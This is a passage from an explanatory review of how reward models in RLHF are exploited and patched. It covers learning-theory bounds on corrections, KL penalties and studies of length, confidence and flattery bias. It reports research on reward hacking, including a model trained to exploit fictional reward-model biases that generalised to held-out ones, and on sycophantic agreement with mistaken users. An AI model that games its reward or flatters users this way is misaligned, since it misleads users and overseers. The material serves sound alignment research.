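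A bigger limitation is that the AUCs measure how well a predictor matches human choices, and the features that explain those choices may not explain the reward model's errors. Some of the strongest features, such as answering the question directly, are ones developers would want to reward.

The list also changes from one dataset to the next. Across all seven, Movva and colleagues report 160 features with reliable descriptions, 98 of which affect people's choices. Many of the 98 overlap, and direct answers and structured formatting do well in nearly every dataset. Other features have opposite effects in different datasets. Flippant jokes help an answer on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt it on HH-RLHF, and HH-RLHF's annotators preferred refusals of violent or illegal requests, while Chatbot Arena's voters disfavored them. The claim that there are only a few features therefore applies to one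 dataset at a time. A developer who mixes several datasets, as is common, has a longer list and may find that a fix for one conflicts with the labels in another.

All of these features come from answers that language models or people wrote without trying to exploit the reward model. An autoencoder with 32 components is unlikely to use one to represent an odd phrase that appears in one such answer in 10,000, even if the reward model badly overrates answers containing it and a policy could learn to write it every time. The study shows that a few features explain a lot on the audit distribution, but other features may matter on the policy-induced distribution.

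Movva and colleagues draw a distinction that helps explain where those others might come from. A dataset's *measurable* preferences are the features on which its paired answers differ, and its *expressed* preferences are the features that predict which answer people chose. If both answers in every pair reflect secular values, or both reflect traditional ones, the dataset can't measure a preference between secular and traditional values, however many people label it.

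The source of a dataset's answers strongly affects what the dataset can measure. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment had the same instructions to start conversations about values. PRISM drew its answers from 21 language models, which differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment had one model write four answers with deliberately different values, so its answers differ more in substance, such as whether they mention the environment.

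The Bradley-Terry formula shows what happens to a feature that never varies. If the score is a weighted sum of features, the predicted probability that A beats B depends only on

w₁ × (difference in feature 1) + w₂ × (difference in feature 2) + …

When the two answers in every training pair are equally flattering, the difference in flattery is always zero, so the reward model's weight on flattery drops out of the loss. A weight of 0.8 then fits the data exactly as well as 0 or −5, but the policy will learn to flatter people if the weight is 0.8 and to insult them if it is −5.

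A reward model can also go wrong when two features vary only together. In the lead example, length added 1.2 points to the padded answer and flattery added 0.8. If every padded answer in the training data is also flattering, and to the same degree, the comparisons determine only the total of 2.0. Bonuses of −1 for length and 3 for flattery would fit equally well, and a policy could then collect 3 points by giving short, flattering answers. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. People assume that the student liked the small classes, but a standard preference model also treats Brown's earlier place in the alphabet as a plausible reason.

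Movva and colleagues found that in Community Alignment, mentioning sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points. Most of the annotators were politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to the environment is an unlikely explanation. The answers had brought up sustainability when people asked about things like building a website or dressing for a formal event. A reward model trained on these preferences could learn to penalise irrelevance, or it could learn to penalise mentions of sustainability even where they are relevant.

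The language model from which the developer built the reward model partly determines the weights that the comparisons leave free. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) scored single words as answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Of two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, the one built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, and the one built on Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

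Across 10 leading reward models, those built on Llama ranked words about individual success higher, while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships. Christian and colleagues found the same split in the underlying language models before any preference training, and it persisted when they trained their own reward models on identical data. *RewardBench 2* similarly reports that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model, whatever their training data. Neither result is an exploit in itself, since the question of what the greatest thing ever is has no agreed answer. But both show that a developer can't find all of a reward model's leanings by studying the comparisons that trained it.

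One remedy is to look for missing variation before paying for labels, and then collect answers that differ in the neglected ways. It's unclear how many ways there are. Wojtowicz and colleagues had language models propose 15 named dimensions along which chatbot answers differ, and these captured about 6% of the variation between embeddings. The same method captured 14–17% for moral dilemmas, films and wines. Judging by the ratio they report, even the best 15 directions a statistical method could find, nameable or not, would capture only about 40% of the variation between chatbot answers. These figures exaggerate the problem, because the answers compared were drawn at random from the whole collection, and much of the variation must be in subject matter. Still, there could be many features that nobody has listed.

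### Many biases, one concept

Exploits that share no visible feature can still be related from the policy's side. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) invented 52 biases that reward models might have, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when it is unsuitable, or to Python variable names in a style that Python programmers avoid. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, on about 520,000 synthetic documents that described these biases as the findings of an Oxford study.

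They then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases, first by fine-tuning it on about 74,000 example answers and then by reinforcement learning. The reward came from a simulated reward model that paid for the 47 and was indifferent to the other five. Those five had little to do with the rest or with one another:

- including a colour word in answers written in Spanish;
- complimenting the user in answers written in Chinese;
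- following a requested poem with more verse about the task;
- ending legal discussions by telling people to call 911 if they have witnessed a crime;
- leaving climate change out of discussions of the environment.

For each bias, Marks and colleagues took the answers in which the policy could have exploited it and counted how often it did.

| Stage | 47 trained biases | 5 held-out biases |
|---|---|---|
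| Original model | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After fine-tuning on examples | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

The original rates aren't zero because some recipes do contain chocolate. Training on documents about the biases changed little. But once further training rewarded the policy for exploiting some of the biases, it exploited the rest at least as readily. Two other choices of held-out biases gave similar results. Without the documents, the held-out rate rose only from 17% to 20%, so this generalization depended largely on text that presented all the biases as things reward models like.

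A few of the fine-tuning examples exploited held-out biases by mistake. These mistakes can't fully explain the rise in the held-out rate, because it also rose in a run without the fine-tuning stage. Reinforcement learning may also have rewarded some answers that contained a held-out bias alongside a trained one. A further test used biases that weren't on the original list. The researchers gave the policy a news article about a new bias, such as a preference for the word "riveting", and asked about something unrelated. The trained policy adopted the new bias more often when the article attributed it to reward models than to groups such as mathematicians or physicists.

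The experiment shows that a policy can treat dozens of unrelated tricks as instances of one thing, which could support either side of the debate. It doesn't show how many biases a real reward model has. All 52 biases were fictional, and Marks and colleagues left real reward models out of the training because those models penalised the answers.

It helps the patcher if that one thing is detectable. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B and found a single internal feature that became active when the policy quoted a country's population for no reason, added needless decimal places, recommended films or urged people to vote. A developer who could recognise such a feature might discourage all of these habits without listing them. But the feature is inside the policy, so the developer would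 have to monitor the policy as well as repair the reward model. The feature also responds mainly to scientific and technical text in the original Llama model, so a crude penalty on it could make the policy worse at chemistry.

Reinforcement learning can normally reinforce an exploit only after it appears in the policy's answers. Here the policy came to exploit the held-out biases more than twice as often as the original model, although the reward function neither rewarded nor penalized them. If a real reward model had overrated those five habits, training would have had far more examples to reinforce. Patching the 47 known biases one at a time would also have left five others that this policy already exploited. The policy had to be given descriptions of them first, but research on the real biases of reward models, including their weakness for flattery, is public and could end up in any language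 model's training data.

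## Under what conditions does a finite number of corrections suffice?

Learning theorists count corrections in a setting called online learning. An algorithm receives one case at a time, predicts yes or no, then is told whether it was right and adjusts. For a reward model, a case is a pair of responses, the prediction is whether the first is better, and each exploit someone finds is a mistake for the developer to correct. Theorists study how many mistakes an opponent could force by choosing the hardest cases.

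*Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) also covers a setting closer to searching for exploits, in which the algorithm proposes a complete rule and someone returns a case that the rule gets wrong, if one exists. Any algorithm that makes at most M mistakes in the first setting needs at most M + 1 proposals in this one.

### Counting corrections

Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate reward models, one of which ranks every pair of answers correctly. For each pair, the developer picks the answer that most of the remaining candidates rank higher. Whenever that choice is wrong, the developer crosses off every candidate that ranked the pair incorrectly, which is at least half of the list. Ten mistakes would leave less than one candidate, but the correct one always stays on the list, so there can be at most nine. In general, this "halving algorithm" makes at most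 log₂(number of candidates) mistakes.

A network with 7 billion 16-bit weights holds 112 billion bits, so 112 billion corrections are enough if some setting of its weights is right. That number is finite, but no developer could collect or store that many corrections.

How much better one can do depends on how the candidates are related. The worst case is a lookup table, which stores a separate verdict for every text. Correcting one verdict gives no information about the others, so an opponent can force one mistake per text, or 10^500 mistakes for short paragraphs.

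Suppose instead that the reward model is right about every text except one, which could be any of the 10^500. The halving bound is about 1,660 corrections, but one is enough, because the developer can trust the model until the bad text appears and then fix it. If there are k unrelated bad texts, the developer needs k corrections in the worst case.

The exact worst-case number of mistakes is called the Littlestone dimension. It is the number that an opponent can guarantee against every algorithm by repeatedly picking a case, waiting for the prediction and declaring it wrong. The opponent can continue as long as at least one candidate agrees with everything declared so far. Littlestone proved that one algorithm never makes more mistakes than this. Before each prediction, it calculates how many more mistakes the opponent could force after each possible verdict, and predicts the verdict that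 would allow more. Each wrong prediction therefore reduces the number of mistakes the opponent can still force.

Littlestone's best-known algorithm, Winnow, suits the view that exploits share a few features. Suppose an answer is bad exactly when it has at least one of three features, but nobody knows which three out of a list of 1,000. Winnow starts with the same weight on every feature and flags an answer when the weights of its features total more than a threshold. If it misses a bad answer, it doubles the weights of the features in that answer. If it flags a good answer, it sets those weights to zero. It makes at most 61 mistakes, and at most 121 if the list has a million features. The number of mistakes therefore stays small even if a developer is very unsure which features matter, provided that the right ones are on the list and a simple rule connects them to quality.

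### A score built from features

The perceptron, an early neural network that computes a weighted sum, is a closer match because reward models produce scores. Each comparison is represented by the features of the better answer minus those of the worse one. The model is right if the weighted sum of these differences is positive. If it isn't, the correction is to add the differences to the weights.

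In *On Convergence Proofs for Perceptrons*, Novikoff (1963) proved that this process stops after finitely many corrections from any starting weights, provided that some set of weights gets every comparison right. The lecture notes *Theory of Neural Networks* (2024) give the usual modern bound of (R/γ)² corrections. R is the length of the longest comparison vector. The margin, γ, is the largest amount by which weights of length 1 can keep every comparison's score above zero.

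The argument for weights that start at zero has three steps:

1. Each correction moves the weights at least γ in the direction of the best weights, so after k corrections they have moved at least kγ that way.
2. A correction happens only when the current weights and the comparison don't point the same way, so it adds at most R² to the squared length of the weights. After k corrections, their length is at most R√k.
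3. The weights can't extend further in one direction than their whole length, so kγ ≤ R√k, which gives k ≤ (R/γ)².

For example, a biased reward model might score answers on length, confidence, flattery and correctness, with starting weights of (1, 1, 1, 0.5). Each exploit is a wrong answer that outscores a correct one by being longer, more confident or more flattering. Subtracting the wrong answer's features from the correct answer's therefore gives a vector of the form (−a, −b, −c, 1), with a, b and c between 0 and 1.

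| Exploit found | Comparison | Weighted sum | Weights after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | (−1, 0, 0, 1) | −0.5 | (0, 1, 1, 1.5) |
| More confident and flattering | (0, −1, −1, 1) | −0.5 | (0, 0, 0, 2.5) |

After two corrections the model scores only correctness, and every comparison of this form comes out at +2.5. Since a, b and c can take infinitely many values, the two corrections have blocked infinitely many exploits. No other choice of exploits of this form could have required a third correction.

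That worked because the correctness feature differed by 1 between right and wrong answers. Suppose the network barely encodes whether an answer is correct, so the feature differs by only 0.01. Then R² is about 3 and γ is 0.01, and the bound on corrections when starting from zero weights rises to about 30,000. Starting from the biased weights, an opponent could force about 130 corrections instead of two.

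The figure of 30,000 is an upper bound. With these comparisons, a perceptron that starts from zero needs only one correction, but that correction makes it penalise length, confidence and flattery, which would be a mistake wherever the better answer is the longer one. If the developer adds comparisons in which the correct answer is sometimes longer, more confident or more flattering, the bound stays the same and an opponent can force roughly 20,000 corrections.

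Finally, suppose we remove the correctness feature. A right answer and a wrong one with the same length, confidence and flattery now differ by (0, 0, 0), so no weights can score the right answer higher. Each correction adds zeros to the weights and leaves them unchanged. The margin is zero, and there is no bound on how many times the developer could correct this pair.

### Why having few features isn't enough

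The perceptron bound doesn't depend on the number of features. If every comparison has length at most 1 and the margin is 0.1, 100 corrections are enough whether there are four features or a million. *Agnostic Online Learning*, by Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz, extends the Littlestone dimension to predictions with a margin and gets the same result for weighted sums.

Having few features does not guarantee a bound either. Suppose that the only feature is length, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that an answer is padded if its length is above some unknown cut-off. An opponent asks about an answer of length 0.5 and declares the model's label wrong, whichever it is. If the label was "padded", the cut-off must be higher, and the opponent next asks about 0.75. If it was "fine", the opponent next asks about 0.25. Each mistake halves the range in which the cut-off could lie, but the opponent can always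 ask about the midpoint of what remains, so the mistakes can continue indefinitely. *The Dimension of Self-Directed Learning* (2024) uses this construction to show that the Littlestone dimension of such thresholds is infinite.

Thresholds are about as simple as a problem can be by another common measure, the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of cases for which every combination of verdicts is possible. Their VC dimension is 1, because no cut-off makes a short answer padded and a longer one fine. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) explains that the VC dimension governs learning from randomly drawn cases, while the Littlestone dimension governs the worst case. After 1,000 random answers, the next one has at most about a 0.2% chance of falling in the gap where the cut-off is still uncertain.

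A policy in training falls between a random source and an opponent. Its answers are far from random because it moves towards those that the reward model overrates, but nothing steers it towards the midpoint of the developer's uncertainty.

Tolerating small errors makes the number of mistakes bounded again. If it doesn't matter when the reward model misplaces the cut-off by up to 1% of the scale, seven mistakes are enough, because they narrow the range to 1/128 of the scale. Measuring length in whole words also bounds the number of mistakes. With 1,024 possible cut-offs, there are at most 10.

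In an intermediate case, the cut-off is a whole number of words with no upper limit. The developer can treat every answer as fine until one proves to be padded. That mistake puts an upper limit on the cut-off, and the developer can then find it by repeatedly halving the remaining range. The number of corrections is always finite, but nobody can bound it in advance because the first padded answer could be of any length. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020) works out exactly when this happens.

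### Which assumptions fail for neural networks

These bounds rest on four assumptions, and retrained reward models violate most of them.

- **The labels are correct.** Human labels often aren't, and some of the mistakes are systematic.
- **Someone finds the exploits.** The bounds limit the number of mistakes but not when they happen. Littlestone points out that an opponent could repeat one familiar case for any length of time before bringing up a new one. A long run without exploits is therefore no proof that few are left.
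- **The model represents quality.** This probably holds for tone and relevance but is much more doubtful for factual accuracy.
- **The learner follows the algorithm.** Ordinary retraining doesn't. The perceptron's features stay fixed while its weights change, but retraining a whole network changes the features too, so a new correction can undo an old one. A developer could freeze the network and retrain only its last layer, which is a weighted sum. But if the frozen features barely register correctness, the margin is tiny and the bound is huge.

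If labels can be wrong in any pattern, no finite bound on mistakes is possible, so Ben-David and colleagues count how many more mistakes the learner makes than the best candidate in hindsight, which they call the learner's "regret". For a Littlestone dimension of 10, their bound allows about 680 extra mistakes in 10,000 cases (6.8%) and about 8,300 in a million (0.8%). The learner's error rate approaches that of the best candidate, which may itself keep making mistakes forever.

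Random errors do much less damage. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, as expected if each independently gave the wrong answer 16% of the time. At that error rate, Ben-David and colleagues' bound on the expected number of real mistakes is only about 2.6 times the halving bound. However, their theorem requires the chance of a wrong label to be below one half in every case. If most people prefer a flattering wrong answer to a plain right one, more of their labels will only train the reward model to prefer it too, and correcting this requires a better judge of the answers.

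### When someone can rewrite the answers

The bounds so far deal with one answer at a time, but a reward model might also need to stay right when someone rewrites an answer, for example by adding compliments. In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) studied yes-or-no predictors that must be right about a case and every permitted rewrite of it. They proved that if a class of predictors has finite VC dimension, a finite number of random examples is enough to learn such a predictor, or one nearly as good as the best in the class if none is perfect. The number of examples can grow exponentially with the VC dimension.

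However, the learner may have to build a predictor outside the class. The paper constructs a class of VC dimension 1 in which any method that picks a single member can fail, however much data it has. This includes choosing the member with the fewest errors on attacked training examples, which is the idea behind ordinary adversarial training. Such methods can fail because each predictor has its own weak spots, and finding one predictor's doesn't reveal another's. The learner that succeeds trains many predictors on different subsets of the data and takes a majority vote. This is a reason to combine several reward models rather than keep repairing one, but only if their weak spots differ, which is unlikely for models trained on the same biased comparisons.

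That learner has to know which rewrites are permitted, and a developer usually doesn't. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) studies a learner that knows nothing about the permitted rewrites and can only ask an attacker for examples that fool its current predictor. Even if the attacker never misses a successful attack, this learner can succeed if and only if the Littlestone dimension is finite. Thresholds on a continuous scale have infinite Littlestone dimension, so a learner that only sees attacks can't learn them, although one that knows the permitted rewrites can.

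Real attackers are imperfect, and for them the paper guarantees only that the final predictor will do well against the same attacker, provided that attacker doesn't adapt. But a policy adapts throughout training, and next year's policy will be a different attacker. The guarantees are also for specially designed algorithms, and the paper reports that no formal guarantee was known at the time for ordinary adversarial training.

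### When leftover exploits do no harm

A KL penalty can make some exploits safe to leave unpatched. Suppose an exploit scores δ points more than a good answer, and the starting policy writes it n times less often. Since the best policy under the penalty scales starting probabilities by e^(r/β), it will write the exploit more often than the good answer only if

δ > β × log n.

In the lead example, the padded answer scores one point more than the plain one and is 40 times rarer. Since log 40 is about 3.7, the padded answer overtakes the plain one only if β is below 0.27. If it were 10^20 times rarer, β would have to be below 0.022. Rare exploits are therefore harmless unless the reward model overrates them by a lot, so it matters how fast the largest errors grow as answers become rarer.

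Heavy-tailed errors grow faster than any multiple of log n, so for any β, some exploits gain more reward than they lose to the penalty. Kwa and colleagues prove this by constructing a policy that matches the starting one except that it writes answers with errors above t slightly more often, with a total probability proportional to 1/t. The following table compares two made-up error distributions. The chance of an error above t is 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed one and e^(−t) in the light-tailed one. In every row, the change in policy adds at least about one point to the average score.

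| Errors boosted | Share of answers | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 100 | 1% | 0.08 nats | 0.94 nats |
| Above 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.013 nats | 0.99 nats |
| Above 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.00003 nats | 1.00 nats |

With a heavy tail, the policy can gain the same point of proxy reward with almost no KL divergence by using rarer and more extreme exploits. Nearly all of its answers stay the same, so the true reward hardly changes. With a light tail, the KL divergence stays close to one nat, and a strong enough penalty outweighs the gain.

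Strictly speaking, no reward model has heavy-tailed errors, because there are finitely many texts of a given length and so the errors have a maximum. Their distribution matters only within the range that training can reach. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models, including scores for 16,000 answers written by a Llama chat model, and ran an automated search for high-scoring token sequences. The best sequence it found was so improbable that writing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 nats, more than best-of-60,000 selection, and would add only about 0.02 to the average score. A stronger search might find worse sequences. Clipping the scores to a fixed range would rule out extreme errors, but all answers beyond the limit would then get the same score.

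Light-tailed errors aren't sufficient either. Kwa and colleagues prove that loosening the penalty makes true reward grow without limit if true reward has no upper limit and the errors are both light-tailed and independent of it. They show why independence matters with a proxy whose errors average zero at every level of quality. Quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Answers with quality between −1 and 1 have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and the proxy scores all other answers perfectly. About one answer in 800 is mediocre but scores above 6 because of error, while about one in a billion scores above 6 because its quality is that high. Selecting for high scores therefore returns mediocre answers almost every time, even though the errors are light-tailed and unbiased.

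Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall even though reward models appear to have light tails. They suggest the answers with the largest errors may have features that people dislike. They also say OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones they tested. If dependence is the explanation, a KL penalty will prevent exploits that are very rare and only moderately overrated, but common exploits such as padding will still need patches.

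## How well can training remove the preference for length, confident tone and flattery?

After several years of work, researchers can remove most of the bonus that reward models give to length or confident tone in controlled tests, though some developers have overcorrected and trained reward models that penalise long answers. The tendency to overrate flattery, in the form of agreement with a mistaken user, has been much harder to remove.

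### Length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied how far training exploits people's preference for longer answers. They used three preference datasets: human judgements of answers to open questions (WebGPT), votes on technical answers from Stack Exchange, and machine-generated preferences between lines of dialogue (RLCD). In all three, the longer answer was preferred slightly more often than the shorter one. After reinforcement learning, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230 on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack Exchange and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

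To find out how much of the rise in reward came from length, they sorted the answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the policy before and after training within each bin. A policy that had learned to write better answers of the same length would earn more reward within the bins. Only 2% of the gain on WebGPT came from within the bins, compared with 27% on the dialogue data and 53% on Stack Exchange, where answers were already close to the length limit. The rest came from longer answers.

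Singhal and colleagues then removed the reward model and rewarded the policy only for coming close to a target length. On WebGPT, language models standing in for human judges preferred this policy's answers to the starting policy's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the real reward model. The results on the other two datasets were just as close. The judges may have favoured length too, but that can't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight samples on WebGPT gave longer answers than the length-trained policy wrote, and these won only 48% of the time. The researchers suggest that the KL penalty discouraged the policy from repeating itself, so it added description instead.

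The obvious fix is to balance the training data so that longer answers win no more often than shorter ones. On WebGPT, this changed the correlation between length and score from 0.72 to −0.13, but it also cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. On the dialogue data, balancing hardly changed the correlation. Adding artificial training pairs worked better, halving the WebGPT correlation to 0.35 with no loss of accuracy. Penalizing length during reinforcement learning stopped the policy from learning on two of the three datasets.

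Developers have since curated their data to remove the preference for length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models to see what remained. Three were from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one was from AllenAI, and one was an older model from 2023 built on DeBERTa, a small network. To test for length bias, they used GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, because a correct solution can stay correct when padded. Each problem had an incorrect solution of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171, and a padded version of the correct one of about 477. A reward model that ignored padding would score the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often with or without the padding.

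| Reward model | Short correct solution wins | Padded correct solution wins | Padded correct solution wins, after the edit described below |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |

The DeBERTa model could not tell correct solutions from wrong ones when they were of similar length, and it chose the padded correct solutions because they were longer. The four newer models have the opposite fault. Padding a correct solution made them prefer a wrong one more often, by 7.5 to 25 percentage points. On these problems, they behave as if they had learned to prefer shorter solutions rather than to ignore padding.

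A reader might reasonably mark down a bloated solution, but not below a wrong one. On the broader mix of prompts in RewardBench 2, however, all four newer models still gave longer answers higher scores on average, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. Some of that is probably deserved, since better answers are sometimes longer. A reward model can therefore underrate long answers on mathematics problems while overrating them elsewhere, so no single correlation can show that the bias has gone.

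### Editing a finished reward model

The last column of the table shows what happened when Fein and colleagues edited the models without retraining them. A reward model first turns the question and answer into a long list of numbers, called an activation, and a final layer turns the activation into a score. The edit removes one direction from the activation:

1. Collect the activations *h* for a set of padded solutions and for a set of short ones.
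2. Subtract the average of the second set from the average of the first, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the "difference-of-means probe", *p*.
3. For every new answer, replace *h* with h − α(p · h)p, where p · h measures how far *h* points along *p*. With α = 1, nothing along *p* is left. This step is called null-space projection.
4. Score the new activation with the old final layer.

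Suppose the activation has only two numbers, and the score is the first plus half the second. A correct answer raises the first number by 1, and padding raises the second by 1, so padding earns half a point. The probe is then (0, 1). Removing it takes away the half point for padding, and a correct answer still earns its full point.

In the real models, the edit closed most of the gap between short and padded solutions, except in Skywork-Llama, where the gap shrank only from 7.5 points to 5.5. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

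Fein and colleagues also used the edited models to pick the best of 64 answers to each prompt, and compared the edit with an earlier correction that estimates the overall relation between length and score and subtracts it. On a set of general instructions, the earlier method reduced the average correlation between length and score across all prompts from 0.32 to 0.04, as intended. But best-of-N selection compares answers to the same prompt, and there the average correlation was 0.12, slightly worse than the uncorrected models' 0.10, which a developer who checked only the overall figure would have missed. The edit, using a new probe built from similar instructions, reduced the same-prompt correlation to 0.04.

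The edit improved the selected answers only modestly, raising their average accuracy on GSM8K from 62.1% to 62.8%, and nearly all of that gain came from the DeBERTa model. Best-of-64 also applies only about 3 nats of optimisation pressure, so the result gives little evidence about whether the edit would keep working in a long reinforcement-learning run, where the policy could also learn to exploit other features.

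### Confident tone

Annotators who can't check an answer may judge it by how sure it sounds. This is partly reasonable, because people who know something tend to say it plainly, so a hedge is some evidence that the answer is wrong. A good patch should therefore keep some of the preference for confidence. The reward model should score plainly stated correct answers highest, followed by hedged correct answers, hedged wrong answers, and plainly stated wrong answers.

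Fein and colleagues took questions from four tests and put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some of the answers. When the correct answer had the hedge and the wrong one didn't, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop was 9.4 points for the DeBERTa model and between 22.6 and 30.6 points for the four newer ones, so other improvements in reward models had not reduced this bias. The models also scored most wrong answers higher without the hedge. On mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama gave the hedged version the higher score less than 1% of the time.

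Removing the direction that separates hedged answers from plain ones nearly eliminated the drop. It also revealed that the activations contained some information about whether the model's own ranking was reliable, which the bonus for confident tone had mostly hidden. Before the edit, a plainly stated correct answer beat its hedged version 92% of the time on questions that the reward model otherwise ranked correctly, and 81% of the time on those it ranked wrongly, averaged over the five models and four tests. After the edit, the figures were 65% and 40%.

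The test was easy because it used the same hedging sentence as the probe. To see whether the edit carried over to other wording, Fein and colleagues looked at 257 cases in RewardBench 2 where the edit had changed which answer scored higher. They asked GPT-5.1 to rate how much uncertainty each answer expressed, from 1 to 10. The answers that won after the edit averaged 3.3, against 2.4 for those that had won before. So the edit generalises beyond one sentence, but the shift is small.

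A correction for confidence bias can be too strong. In a further test, Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each answer and measured how well the label that scored highest predicted whether the reward model was right. Removing the confidence directions completely raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen 8B. In Skywork-Llama it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, because the edit destroyed useful information along with the bias. At half strength (α = 0.5), the edit left Skywork-Llama's correlation unchanged and raised the AllenAI model's from 0.27 to 0.33. The right strength varies from model to model, and a developer needs questions with known answers to find it.

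They also found a bias that nobody had reported in reward models before, towards options in certain positions in a list. When they moved the correct option between positions A and D on mathematics questions, the standard deviation of the DeBERTa model's accuracy was 27.7 points, and the edit cut this to 4.3. The edit reduced the AllenAI model's standard deviation only from 10.8 to 7.9, and Skywork-Llama didn't improve at all.

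### Agreement with the user

Flattery covers both praise and agreement, which researchers usually group together as sycophancy. Praise is fairly easy to train away because it often comes in recognisable phrases. Agreement is harder because it is a fault only when the user is wrong.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed that sycophancy was common in the assistants of the time. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user suggested a wrong answer, even tentatively, the accuracy of Meta's LLaMA 2 fell by up to 27%.

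They traced part of the problem to the preference data. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more authoritative, then used logistic regression to predict people's choices from these comparisons. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the strongest predictors, and truthfulness also helped. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

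The regression was right 71.3% of the time, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. The regression did much better than Movva and colleagues' 32 features did on the same dataset. GPT-4 read the full answers and could judge properties that an embedding misses, though its verdict on each feature may also have reflected its overall opinion of the answer. Either way, the result favours the view that a short list of features can account for most of what a reward model learns, as long as there is a way to measure them.

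To test the reward model behind Claude 2, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. They compared a persuasive answer that agreed with the user to two truthful ones, a bare correction and a correction that explained why the user was wrong. The reward model scored the agreeing answer above the bare correction 95% of the time, but some of that preference may have come from length or apparent effort, since the bare correction gave no details. The correction with an explanation is a fairer comparison. It usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

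Fein and colleagues found that the problem was smaller in newer reward models but had not disappeared. They kept only the questions that a reward model answered correctly by itself, then added a line in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The DeBERTa model then preferred the answer that agreed with the user 63% of the time, compared with 58% for AllenAI's model and between 24% and 43% for the three Skywork models.

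The edit that had worked for length and tone failed for flattery. On BigBench, one of the tests, it cut Skywork-Qwen 8B's rate of siding with a wrong user from 37% to 16%. But on questions where the reward model was wrong and the user suggested the right answer, it also cut the rate of siding with the user from 57% to 17%. For the AllenAI model on mathematics questions, the edit raised the rate of siding with a wrong user from 76% to 89% and lowered the rate of siding with a user who correctly disagreed with the model from 96% to 28%.

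The two-number example shows how this can happen. Suppose that agreeing with the user raises the first number by 0.6 and the second by 0.8, which earns one point. Correctness also raises the first number. Removing the direction (0.6, 0.8) takes away the point for agreement but also cuts the reward for a correct answer from 1 to 0.4.

Fein and colleagues tested how much of each bias lies along a single direction. They trained a simple classifier to separate two kinds of answer by their activations, removed the direction it used, and trained another classifier on what remained. The table gives the range of AUCs across the five reward models, where 0.5 again means guessing.

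| What the classifier separates | First classifier | After removing one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Padded and short answers | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Hedged and plain answers | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Positions in a list | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Agreement with wrong users and with right ones | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |
| Different models' writing styles | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |

For hedging and list position, one direction contains nearly everything a linear classifier can find. The same is roughly true of length, except in the smallest Skywork model, where the second classifier still reached 0.77. Fein and colleagues removed only one direction each time, so their experiment shows whether one direction is enough, but not how many a more complicated bias takes up.

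They take the table as independent evidence that some biases are simple and others complex. It only partly supports that division, because writing style was about as hard to detect after one removal as length was. The row on agreement is more informative because the first classifier could barely tell agreement with wrong users from agreement with right ones, so a linear edit is unlikely to remove one and keep the other.

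Writing style is the other bias that Fein and colleagues class as complex. They calculated how much more probable each answer was under one language model than under nine others, and correlated this with the reward model's score. The correlations averaged only about 0.1, but all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The experiment didn't rule out that answers in that style were better, so some of the higher scores could be deserved.

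### Retraining against a bias

Retraining can change the activations, so in principle it can separate features that an edit can't. Three recent methods are designed to stop the score from depending on spurious features, and they differ in how much the developer has to know beforehand.

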